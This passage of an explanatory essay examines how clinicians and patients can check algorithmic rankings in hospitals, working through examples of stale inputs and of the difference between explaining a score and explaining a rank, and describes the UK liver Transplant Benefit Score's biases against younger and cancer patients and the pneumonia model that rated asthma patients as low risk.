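# Can clinicians check why a hospital algorithm ranked a patient as low priority?

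## What it takes to check why a patient was ranked low

Many hospitals and transplant services use software to help decide which patients come first. The software uses each patient's record to predict how likely an outcome is, such as dying within a year or suddenly getting worse within hours, and ranks the patients by that prediction. Staff then use the ranking to decide who gets a visit from the emergency team, an intensive care bed, a donor organ or a place in an extra care programme.

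A doctor on a night shift might find one of her patients near the bottom of such a list when she has just examined him and thinks he is getting worse. She can treat him herself, but the emergency team works down the list, so she also has to persuade other people that the list is wrong. It may be right, because the software may have detected a reassuring trend over twelve hours that a single examination cannot show. To judge whether the ranking reflects more information than she has, or less, she would need to know three things that the number on the screen doesn't show: what data went in, what the software did with them, and how far to trust the result for a patient like him.

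### From the record to the ward

The software first pulls the patient's blood pressure, blood results, age and diagnoses from the electronic record. A model turns these into a risk score, such as the predicted chance that the patient will deteriorate within eight hours. A ranking rule then turns scores into something staff can act on, by sorting patients from highest to lowest, applying a cut-off or setting off an alert. Finally, a staff member may or may not go to the patient's bed.

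Clinicians can check some scores without a computer. The National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians recommends in the United Kingdom, gives points to each vital sign according to fixed ranges and adds them up. A heart rate of 40 or below, for example, earns three points. A nurse with the table can check the total in a minute, and *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System* lists simplicity and ease of interpretation among the main strengths of such scores. Models that learn their own weights from past patients are harder to follow. In *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment*, Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2022) built one from live hospital records to help busy clinicians decide whom to see first. It displays the main factors behind each result.

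Every model has a target, the outcome its developers built it to predict, which may differ from what the doctor cares about. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about a deterioration tool. The tool actually predicts whether an existing early warning score will reach its alarm level. If a patient got worse but the score stayed below that level, the target would count that patient as having stayed well.

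The ranking rule can also obscure a patient's score. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes an intensive care model in Bern that recomputes its scores every five minutes and sounds an alarm when a score passes a threshold. The model then silences further alarms for that patient for a set period, which grows longer if the patient remains at high risk. So when no alarm sounds, the patient may have a low score, or a high score that set off an alarm earlier.

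### Why she may not get an answer

An algorithm is opaque when the people who act on its output, or who live with its effects, cannot find out what produced that output. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, traced opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company hides its formula, perhaps to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of knowledge, where the formula is available but the reader has never learned to read code or statistics. The third is complexity, where even experts cannot follow the calculation. The circulatory model in Bern, for example, expands 25 clinical variables into almost 600 features and feeds those to a large collection of decision trees. A doctor could not trace a single score through it even if every line were published. A glass-box model would help here, because a person can read and follow its complete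 calculation, input by input.

In hospitals, a fourth source of opacity is missing records. Even with a public formula that has only five inputs, a doctor with a statistics degree cannot check last night's score unless the hospital stored the values the model used and recorded which version was running. Noori and colleagues point out that the audit logs of electronic health records, which timestamp activity in the system, do not capture the use of AI models, and that no widely adopted standard exists for recording it.

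They propose a prediction log that records the data used, the model version, the output, the user and the time for each run. Their format has nine fields, with room for what later happened to the patient and for staff comments. With such a log, an investigator can replay a prediction by running the same version on the logged data and checking whether the output matches. The investigator can then change one input at a time to see which ones affect the output. The log can store references to the patient's record instead of the values themselves, which exposes less private information. But the hospital must then also keep the old values, because a replay on data that someone has since corrected would test a different prediction.

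### Six questions

For any patient with a doubtful rank, the doctor, or whoever looks into the case later, has six things to find out.

1. Which data did the model use, and how old were they? A stale input is a measurement that was correct when staff took it and no longer describes the patient.
2. Which version of the model ran? Developers retrain and repair their models, and the manual may describe an earlier one.
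3. What did the developers build it to predict?
4. How did the inputs move this patient's score?
5. Which rule turned the score into a rank, a cut-off or an alert?
6. How often is the model right for patients like this one?

The display that Brankovic and colleagues built answers question 4, and software that offers to explain a score generally goes no further. But a true answer to question 4 is not enough to expose a bad score, as an invented example of a small ward shows.

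The ward has three patients, and its model uses two inputs. One is age. The other is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen; a value of 1 is healthy and 4 is worrying. The formula is:

log-odds of deterioration = −3 + 0.8 × (lactate − 1) + 0.03 × (age − 60)

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that effects can be added together. The corresponding probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of zero mean 50% and negative log-odds mean less than that. The ranking rule sorts the patients from highest to lowest log-odds, and tonight the emergency team has time for two of them.

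| Patient | Age | Lactate in the record | Log-odds | Risk score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 4 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 2 | −1.6 | 0.17 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 1 (nine hours old) | −3.3 | 0.04 | 3 |

The doctor asks why her patient, B, is ranked last, and the software displays "low lactate". This correctly describes the calculation. Compared with the average of the three patients, B's lactate lowers his log-odds by 1.07, more than his age, which lowers them by 0.50. But the blood sample is nine hours old, and his lactate is now 4. With that value, his log-odds rise to −0.9 and his score becomes 0.29, which ranks him above C.

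Nothing in the model was secret or complicated, and the arithmetic was correct. The right version ran, the target was the one the doctor cares about, and the rule sorted the scores as it should. Only question 1 reveals the fault. If anything, the explanation made things worse, because "low lactate" sounds like good news about the patient but described an old test result. The problem also occurs outside this invented example. Noori and colleagues found that scores from the working model in Bern tended to fall as blood results aged, even in patients who were about to deteriorate.

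### Why explaining a score does not explain a rank

If B's new lactate had come back as 3, his score would have risen from 0.04 to 0.15, but he would still have ranked last because C's score is 0.17. To rank above C, he would have needed a lactate above about 3.1. That threshold depends on C's age and blood results, so an explanation of B's score alone would not include it.

When B's true lactate is entered, C drops out of the two places the team can cover, although nothing about C has changed. If C's doctor asked the software for reasons, the explanation would be the same as an hour before. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) states the general case, using bank loans as its example: if only k people can receive something scarce, the k-th highest score becomes the cut-off. Here k is two, and correcting B's lactate raises the cut-off from C's score of 0.17 to 0.29.

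*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) shows that what explains a score can differ greatly from what explains a rank, even when everyone knows the formula. In its toy example, a college ranks eight applicants by a score that gives 40% of the weight to grades, 40% to a test and 20% to an essay, and interviews the top four. Ranking by the essay alone produces the same four in the same order. The essay has the smallest weight but does the most to separate the applicants, because the stronger ones differ little in grades and test results. The paper also examines a real ranking of 189 American computer science departments by their publications. At Texas A&M, interdisciplinary work contributed most to the department's score, while work on computer systems contributed most to its rank. The department's work on theory lowered its score but slightly improved its rank.

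This example is about colleges, but the same arithmetic applies wherever patients compete for places. It does not apply under a fixed cut-off, such as the alarm threshold in Bern, where each patient's alert depends on that patient's own scores. Explaining the score then comes much closer to explaining the result.

### At the bedside, after harm, and over many patients

The doctor on the night shift has a few minutes to check a ranking. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 clinicians about what they wanted from a tool. Ten wanted it to show information they could use, such as trends in vital signs, and nine wanted it to use the patient's history and other context. Seven asked for short, optional explanations. Six wanted to see how certain the prediction was and where it might be biased, and one doctor asked for "shades of confidence". The interviewers also showed the clinicians cases in which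 two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same warning. The disagreement bothered them little as long as the warning was accurate.

That attitude is sensible for a warning, because whoever responds will examine the patient whatever the stated reason. A low rank doesn't prompt anyone to visit the patient, so a bad reason for it may never be caught by an examination. The interviews record what clinicians say they want from a tool that works. Because every prediction in the scenarios was correct, they can't show how clinicians would handle a low rank given for a bad reason.

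If B collapses at dawn, someone else will have to check his ranking, perhaps weeks later. By then his record will show a lactate of 4, and without a log an investigator would struggle to see how the model arrived at 0.04. With a log, the investigator could replay the case and quickly find out how, but not who was at fault. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* lists the possible causes of a bad output: the model, the input data, the local workflow, the user interface and the degree of human oversight. At least three of these could apply to B's case, because nobody had sent a fresh sample, the screen did not show the age of the old one, and the model treated a nine-hour-old value as current.

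The wider systems for learning from such cases are limited. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of adverse events involving medical devices, and the agency had authorised 950 devices with AI functions by August 2024. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, it is unclear how well the database captures problems specific to AI devices. A Dutch team planning to test a blood culture tool writes in *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* that the leading reporting guidelines for medical AI are not designed to assess how an algorithm's errors affect individual patients.

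Nobody can answer question 6 by studying a single case. If the model correctly gives a hundred patients a score of 0.04, about four of them will still deteriorate, and B might have been one of the four. Answering the question requires an audit, which is a systematic check of a model's inputs, outputs and results over many patients. Under the frameworks that *Beyond ideals* reviews, the auditor can be a developer or a user such as a clinician, and needs the datasets, the test results, the decisions taken and details of any later changes to the system. An audit can reveal differences in accuracy between groups of patients that a bedside check would miss. In Bern, accuracy in predicting respiratory failure was 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those aged 65 and over, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

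Audits can also mistake a doctor's correction for the model's success. Suppose the doctor ignores the list and treats B in time, and he recovers. The data now contain a patient with a low score who did well, so an auditor who compares only scores with outcomes will credit the model. *From eminence to evidence to intelligence-based medicine* proposes a design for emergency departments that could avoid this. A separate auditing algorithm, under its own governance board, compares the model's output, the clinicians' documented decision and the patient's final outcome for each case. A reviewer can then at least see that someone overruled the list before B recovered.

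## The UK liver transplant score

The seven hospitals that transplant livers into adults in the United Kingdom share one national waiting list. When a liver becomes available from a donor who has died of a brain injury, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, uses a computer to rank the patients on the list. The organisation then offers the liver to the patient at the top and, if that patient's surgeons decline, to the next patient. The Transplant Benefit Score, introduced on 20 March 2018, determines the order for most adults.

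Before the national list, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, as *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) describes, and regional systems gave priority to the sickest patients. The national list left local doctors with much less choice. A doctor on a ward can still examine and treat a patient whom the software ranks last, but a liver specialist with a low-ranked patient depends on the next offer. She therefore has more reason to check the ranking, though she can do less about it if she has doubts.

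### Two predictions and a subtraction

In November 2013 a working group began to compare ways of offering livers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), its task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that a scheme can prioritise the sickest patients (need), those who will live longest with the new liver (utility), or those whose lives the liver would lengthen most (benefit). The group recommended a scheme based on benefit in November 2014.

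The score is how long the computer predicts a patient would live with the liver on offer, minus how long it predicts the same patient would live without a transplant. The first prediction depends partly on the donor, so each new liver produces new scores and a new order, and no patient has a fixed place on the list.

Both predictions come from survival models. A reader's comment below an essay on the scheme, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, identifies them as Cox regressions, a standard method in medical statistics. Such a model starts from a reference curve, S₀(t), which gives the share of reference patients still alive after t years, and then bends the curve to fit the individual:

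S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the patient's values, such as age or a blood result, and the b's are weights that the developers estimated from past patients. Suppose 80% of reference patients are alive after one year. If a patient's weighted values add up to 0.69, then exp(0.69) is about 2, and his chance of surviving the year is 0.80 squared, or 64%. If they add up to zero, his predicted survival matches the reference curve.

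The area under the curve from today to year five gives the average number of years that such a patient lives within that period. The score is the difference between two of these areas:

Transplant Benefit Score = (years lived out of the next five with this liver) − (years lived out of the next five without a transplant)

Descriptions for the public often loosely call this a comparison of the chances of being alive in five years, which is a different quantity. Two groups of patients could each have a 50% chance of being alive after five years but differ in how long they live on average over that period. The average would be about 2.5 years if all the deaths came in the first week, and almost five if they all came in the last.

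Narayanan and colleagues count 28 variables in the score, usually described as 21 about the patient and 7 about the donor. The October 2025 policy lists 22. Sixteen describe the patient, including age, type of liver disease, kidney function, bilirubin, sodium, previous abdominal surgery and the year of joining the list. Four of the sixteen apply only to patients with liver cancer: hepatitis C, the size of the largest tumour, the number of tumours and a tumour marker in the blood. The other six describe the donor, including age, diabetes and cause of death. Donor type is also one of the six, but it currently has no effect because the score ranks offers from only one type of donor.

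The score uses one model for survival on the waiting list and another for survival after transplant. Each model has separate equations for patients with and without cancer, because the developers drew on two different sources of data, so there are four equations in total. The table of factors gives no weights, so a reader can see that age counts but not in which direction or by how much.

### Why the older patient comes first

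About 85% of patients are alive five years after a liver transplant, and Narayanan and colleagues put average survival over those five years at roughly 4.5 years for most groups. A younger patient who would live 4.0 of the next five years without a transplant would therefore score 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5. An older patient who would live 2.5 years without one would score 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.0 and get the offer.

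Because the first number is about 4.5 for nearly everyone, it barely affects the ranking. Sorting patients by 4.5 minus their survival without a transplant gives the same order as sorting them by survival without a transplant, shortest first. The designers chose a scheme based on benefit, but it ranks patients mostly by need. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, since modelling survival after transplant was supposed to be the main advantage over the old system. They trace the first public mention of the problem to an exchange of comments about a paper, some ten years after the developers built the algorithm. They think the simulations run before launch already showed clear signs of it.

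The five-year limit leaves out most of what a younger patient stands to gain. We can extend the example with invented death rates to show how much. After year five, the younger transplant recipient has a yearly death rate of 3% and the older one 10%. Without a transplant, each has a constant rate that matches the figures above, about 9% a year for the younger patient and 32% for the older.

| Period counted | Years gained by the younger patient | Years gained by the older patient | Who comes first |
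|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5 | 2.0 | Older |
| 10 years | 1.9 | 4.8 | Older |
| 20 years | 5.7 | 8.0 | Older |
| 30 years | 9.3 | 9.2 | Younger, barely |
| Whole life | 22.1 | 9.9 | Younger |

Over a whole lifetime, the younger patient's gain is much larger than the older patient's. But the older patient still ranks higher if the period is extended from five years to ten, or even twenty, because the younger patient's extra years are decades away and a longer period also adds to the older patient's gain. If untreated liver disease becomes more dangerous with time, as it often does, the order would reverse sooner than in this table. Still, adding a few more years of follow-up data to the model may help younger patients less than one would expect.

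The developers chose a five-year limit because they had no data for longer periods. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group said in an official consultation that the limit would understate the gain for younger patients. It also pointed out that children and small adults have their own priority for small livers, while young adults of ordinary size compete with everyone else. Narayanan and colleagues call the fault a mismatch between what the score predicts and what people want to predict, much as in a care-management score that predicted cost instead of need. They add that the developers discussed the five-year limit in a 2024 paper without mentioning its effect on young patients.

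There is a reasonable argument for the score's ranking. In the example, the older patient would live about three years on average without a transplant and the younger one almost eleven, so the younger patient can wait for another liver but the older one probably can't. A lifetime score would also rank older patients so low that many would never be offered a liver, and it would depend on predictions that nobody could check for decades.

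That defence works only if the patients ranked first are the more urgent cases. Attia and colleagues tested how age affects the ranking in a population-based modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024. Seven patient organisations quote its conclusion in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The old system measured severity with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a simpler score based on blood tests. Attia and colleagues found that the predicted benefit for older patients, even some who were not sick enough to qualify for the list, exceeded that of many younger patients with a UKELD above 60, which they class as highly urgent. If that is right, the younger patient in such a pair is sicker by the older measure, and urgency doesn't justify ranking the older patient first.

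Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist at the University of Birmingham, went further in the Financial Times, saying that no patient under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill. The modelling study supports a weaker claim about many younger patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers actual transplants from March 2018 to September 2025, found that the age mix of people who received livers from brain-dead donors differed between periods by more than chance would explain (p = 0.00066). The p-value does not show which age groups' share rose.

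### A tumour that lengthened life

A similar investigation revealed a second fault. In March 2023 Attia and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that the algorithm predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without the cancer. Longer predicted survival on the list means a smaller benefit and a lower rank. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because of the pandemic.

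This can happen even when each equation looks reasonable on its own. Suppose the equation for patients without cancer predicts that a man will live 2.5 of the next five years without a transplant. His doctors then find a small tumour, so the computer switches to the cancer equation, which predicts 3.5 years from the same blood results. If his predicted survival after a transplant is 4.5 years in both cases, his score falls from 2.0 to 1.0. A larger tumour might reduce the 3.5 years to 3.2, which would look sensible to anyone reading only the cancer equation. Someone would have to run the same man's data through both equations to see that finding a tumour had raised his predicted survival without a transplant.

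Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the original data may have been younger or healthier in other respects. A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk had learned a similarly misleading pattern, but that odd result was visible in the model itself. The essay notes that finding the problem in the transplant score requires simulating a population of patients. So even in a glass-box model, a fault in how two readable parts combine can be hidden.

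Supporters of the score replied in *The Lancet* later in 2023. According to the reader's comment below the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and that they fare badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Qu and Schmelzle added that the critics' preferred alternative, an older severity score from the United States, also has problems with cancer patients. These replies give a medical reason why the average cancer patient on the list might live longer while waiting, but they don't explain why a tumour should add a year to the prediction for one particular man. NHS Blood and Transplant revised the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and Narayanan and colleagues describe this as correcting the bias against cancer patients. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether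 the revision had worked.

### Sarah Meredith and the web calculator

In November 2023 the Financial Times published an investigation that followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. She needed a liver and discovered by accident that a score would decide whether she got one. As Narayanan and colleagues retell the story, her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of the algorithm. No doctor could override the score, and she found no process for appealing it. When she asked the National Health Service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

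In a 2018 notice titled *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced*, PSC Support told people on the waiting list to expect a letter explaining the new system. But a patient can't work out her own score from a letter that describes the scheme in general terms, and the letter doesn't help her if her doctors can't answer the questions it raises.

Meredith eventually found a web application that calculates the score. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who co-authored research on the score's failures, had built it with his team. Using it, she realised how strongly the score worked against younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues say this disproves the idea that algorithms are inscrutable, because a patient can learn how a system behaves in her own case without understanding how it works internally.

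A calculator lets a person keep every blood result fixed, change the age from 31 to 61 and compare the two scores. This shows how the inputs affect the score better than a list of important factors could. However, the calculator does not show a patient which values NHS Blood and Transplant held for her on a given night, or whether it used the same version of the equations as the calculator. The calculator also has no data on the other patients on the list, so it cannot show her rank.

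An outside team could build the tool because the score consists of ordinary regression equations that the team was able to obtain and reproduce. No outsider could have done this with a commercial secret. The formula was still opaque to the patients whose treatment it decided. In their statement of April 2025, the patient organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to have the calculation peer reviewed and to present it in a form that patients could follow, because the weight of each factor was unclear to them.

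### From score to rank

Even a correct score only partly determines a patient's rank, because the ranking rule has several steps before and after the score. Patients with sudden liver failure come first, followed by some children with liver cancer, patients who need a liver together with another organ, and a few other groups. If the donor is under 45 and meets certain other conditions, surgeons must consider splitting the liver so that a child can have the smaller part.

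The remaining livers go to adults who can wait, who are divided into two lists. The first holds patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, ranked by benefit score. The second holds patients with variant syndromes, whose liver disease is less immediately life-threatening but makes them miserable, for example through unbearable itching. They are ranked by waiting time. For each donor, the computer picks a list at random, with a 90% chance of choosing the first and a 10% chance of choosing the second. The ninety-month review confirms that the draw works as intended, with 4,419 livers going to the first list and 491 to the second.

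The first list includes only patients within 20 kg of the donor's weight, and blood group affects their order. Suppose a donor weighs 85 kg and has blood group O. The patient with the highest score weighs 60 kg, so the computer leaves her out. The patient with the second-highest score has blood group A, and group A patients come after everyone in groups O, B and AB for a group O liver. The offer goes to the third patient. If either of the first two asked why she was passed over, an accurate explanation of her score would not answer her question.

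The computer calculates scores to five decimal places and breaks any tie in favour of the lower registration number. The surgeons then have 45 minutes to accept or decline the offer. Patients who received named offers had a median of two, but 69 had eleven or more, and one had 34. So a patient can reach the top of the list repeatedly and still not receive a liver because of the donor organ or the surgeon's judgement.

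### Reconstructing one rank on one date

The data used to calculate the score are often weeks old. Transplant centres are supposed to send in new test results at least every three months, and the computer uses the latest ones. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) covers all 481 patients whom the score could rank on 29 October 2025. The service had received data in the past 30 days for 221 of them. For 111, nearly a quarter, the data were more than two months old, and for 40 they were past the three-month limit. Ten of 70 patients in Leeds had data past the limit, compared with none of 60 in Edinburgh.

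A patient who has become sicker since the last form therefore ranks too low, like the man with the nine-hour-old lactate in the invented ward. A busy hospital can lower its own patients' ranks this way without anyone noticing. Old results also affect other patients' places on the list, because someone with fresh results may rank above or below people whose results date from the summer.

The scheme itself has also changed. The ninety-month review records most of the changes, and the last one in this table comes from the October 2025 policy.

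| Date | What changed | Effect on anyone checking an old rank |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 19 September 2019 | An unexpected, untested change arrived together with updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes and affected how many named patients appeared on the lists | The official rule does not reproduce the lists from these days |
| 27 March to 9 July 2020 | Because of the pandemic, centres could use an offer for any patient | The rank did not decide who got the liver |
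| January to April 2021 | Centres suspended patients who were not urgent | Many usual competitors were missing |
| 4 October 2022 | New weights and new reference curves | The same patient and donor give a different score |
| 23 May 2023 | The weight for being in hospital went to zero in the equations for patients without cancer | A hospital stay no longer affects these patients' scores |
| August 2025 | Time in intensive care no longer counts when deciding whether a liver is suitable for splitting | Suitability for splitting is itself one of the donor factors, so it may alter scores |

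The 2023 change shows how a published list of inputs can mislead. The October 2025 policy still lists hospital stay as a patient factor. It notes that donor type currently has no effect, but includes no such note for hospital stay. A doctor reading the table would reasonably assume that admitting a patient without cancer affects the patient's score.

Rankings from the eight days in 2019 are harder to check. Suppose the family of a woman who died on the list wants to know why she did not get a liver that became available on 14 September that year. An investigator would need her last form as it stood that day, the donor's details, the original 2018 equations and the faulty program, because the intended program would produce a different list. The investigator would also have to know whether the random draw selected her list, whether a patient in a more urgent group got the liver first, and which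 other patients were active, with each person's weight, blood group and latest results. Without the other patients' data, the investigator could recalculate her score but not her rank.

Much of this information probably exists. NHS Blood and Transplant could extract all 21,278 forms that centres had submitted since December 2017, and the ninety-month review could count the offers made to each patient. The liver scheme therefore has far better records than a hospital that keeps no prediction log. The difficulty is assembling this information for one patient and keeping other people's medical records private. One modest answer would be to give the patient her own score for a particular liver, the version of the score used, and the recipient's score without a name. She would see how close she came, but she would still have to trust that the other scores were right.

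### Fewer deaths, with some doubt about why

The strongest reason to keep a score like this is that it may save lives. Narayanan and colleagues criticise the score but accept that follow-up studies found more lives were saved than under the old system. The patient organisations also accept that fewer people die while waiting.

The yearly figures in the ninety-month review are more mixed, with clear improvement in the best years and none, or a slight worsening, in the worst. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults on the elective list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Afterwards, the share ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after. Survival in the first year after transplant did not change significantly.

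A comparison of deaths before and after 2018 can't separate the effect of the formula from that of the national list. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement came from sharing livers across the country, which would help very sick patients in regions that previously had too few livers, whatever formula ranked them. During the same period, the pandemic closed transplant programmes for months, and the share of new patients who received a liver within a year varied between 59% and 74%.

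A lower total number of deaths cannot answer the complaint of younger patients either. A scheme could prevent a hundred deaths among people in their sixties and cause ten among people in their thirties, and the total would still fall by ninety. Whether that trade is acceptable is a moral question, and people can debate it only if they know the trade is being made. In the first years of the UK scheme, few people knew this unless they read the specialist literature.

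Another fair point in the score's defence, from the comment below the essay, is that the old system also ranked patients by a statistical formula, though a shorter one, and that any system for allocating too few livers needs some rule. The alternative to a score is a committee or a consultant, whose reasons may be even harder to examine. Other people can at least find and prove errors in a regression, as Attia and colleagues did.

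### The review, and the missing appeal

Patients in the UK have long been able to appeal about liver transplants, but only about joining the list. Since 2011, a National Appeals Panel has considered people who fall outside the standard criteria. By 2020 it had received 149 appeals and approved 128. The panel's decisions do not change the ranking of patients already on the list. Meredith was on the list but kept ranking below others, and there was no procedure for appealing that.

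A doctor who thinks the score has undervalued her patient has one alternative, a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped. These livers go to a nearby transplant centre, which chooses the recipient itself. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. Its response, *NLOS*, calls these livers a lifeline for some patients whom the national scheme disadvantages. However, such donors supplied more than half of the livers offered in the first ninety months but only 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants, and according to the policy, their livers are about twice as likely as usual to fail after transplant.

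NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025, with surveys and meetings for patients. According to the charity's response of 29 September, the draft report recommended a score centred on need, with measures that could include quality of life, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended a tool for patients and doctors to calculate scores, and a process for appealing priority. The charity supported all of these recommendations and argued that patients cannot appeal meaningfully unless they can see and understand their scores. It was alarmed to read that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had never been implemented in the live system.

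The present score mostly measures need, and a score based openly on need would make that clear. This change would not by itself help younger patients, because older patients in the worked example already gain their lead from the need model. The advice on age matters more for younger patients, and its effect will depend on what "adjusted" turns out to mean. Narayanan and colleagues dislike just deleting age from the inputs. They would rather collect better data, or constrain the algorithm so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair.

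The medical director and senior managers of NHS Blood and Transplant make the final decision. In November 2025, the organisation's statisticians were still examining what effects the recommendations would have, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote both critical papers by Attia and colleagues, and Mumford heads the organisation's transplant statistics. The announcement included no new formula or starting date, and as of October 2026 no decision on a replacement score appears to be public.

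## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Researchers had to simulate patients to discover how cancer affected a patient's UK liver score. In the 1990s, a team in Pittsburgh found a comparable fault in a pneumonia model by reading a single rule, which rated patients with asthma as low risk.

The team belonged to the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, a collaboration between doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. As Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, the researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs far less than a hospital stay. A model would predict each patient's risk of dying. Doctors would then admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics,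 so a patient whose score was wrongly low could be sent home instead of admitted.

### Eight models and a strange rule

The data came from 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues built eight models using data from 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the remaining 4,352. One was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as in the invented ward. Another was a neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums. It had about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it is difficult to see what such a network has learned by inspecting it.

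The eight models performed almost equally well. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died, and the models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point over the whole range that the team examined. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a future study would need at least 27,000 patients to reliably detect a difference in performance between logistic regression and any of the other models. The models differed much more in size. One needed only nine facts about the patient and ten numbers, few enough to fit on a sheet of paper.

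Another model consisted of rules, for example that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 is at low risk. The doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low risk to die. One set of rules met this standard, labelling 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, of whom 15 died, but it classified only 45% of all patients correctly. The set that classified the most patients correctly, 90%, labelled almost everybody as low risk, including 422 people who died.

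On one of the project's datasets, the program also produced the rule that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia than other people. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes this rule, but the 1995 paper on the rules and the 1997 comparison don't mention it. Caruana had worked on the original project.

### Why the rule was true and still dangerous

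The rule described the data correctly. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if they stayed at home, but only 5% die in intensive care, and the average for all pneumonia patients is 11%. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the data contain only the 5% death rate, and an accurate model will rank these patients as safer than average. If a hospital sends them home because of this ranking, they lose intensive care and 20% of them die. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care.

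In their 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a hospital patient with a very low probability of dying would also have a very low probability of dying at home. They knew that data on hospital patients alone were not ideal, but pointed out that nobody could ethically send severely ill people home at random to get better data. The assumption fails for asthma patients. The fault therefore lies in the target, the third of the six questions, because the models predicted the risk of death after the usual care, while doctors needed to know the risk without it.

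Predicting a different outcome would have removed part of the problem. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home throughout. It predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. Under this definition, an asthma patient whom intensive care rescues from respiratory failure is recorded as having a dire outcome. A patient who is admitted there as a precaution and recovers would still be recorded as having done well.

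### The decision against the neural network

The team reasoned that if the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural network surely had too. The team could have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients. But according to Caruana and colleagues, the team worried more about patterns it had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team judged the network too risky for real patients and went ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight.

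A common way to measure how much accuracy this decision gave up is to compare the models' AUCs. A model's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the bad outcome than to one who doesn't. Caruana and colleagues report a large gap, with 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures come from the second dataset, and Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper includes details that make the gap look less impressive. In that paper, logistic regression scored 0.83 when the team trained it on 800 or 1,200 patients and fell to 0.77 only with all 1,601, possibly because of how the team selected its inputs. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.85, and its difference from the network could have been due to chance. On the larger dataset, Caruana and colleagues report that the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02.

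The 2005 paper also makes the best case for caring about small differences. At one cut-off, the network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, and five of them also did. Following the network's advice in every American emergency department would have saved an estimated $1.5 billion a year. However, 132 of the 394 had received hospital treatment, and the estimate assumes that they would have done just as well without it, an assumption that can fail badly for patients with asthma.

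### Curves that a doctor can read and change

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a glass-box model that was more flexible than logistic regression. It adds up one curve for each input:

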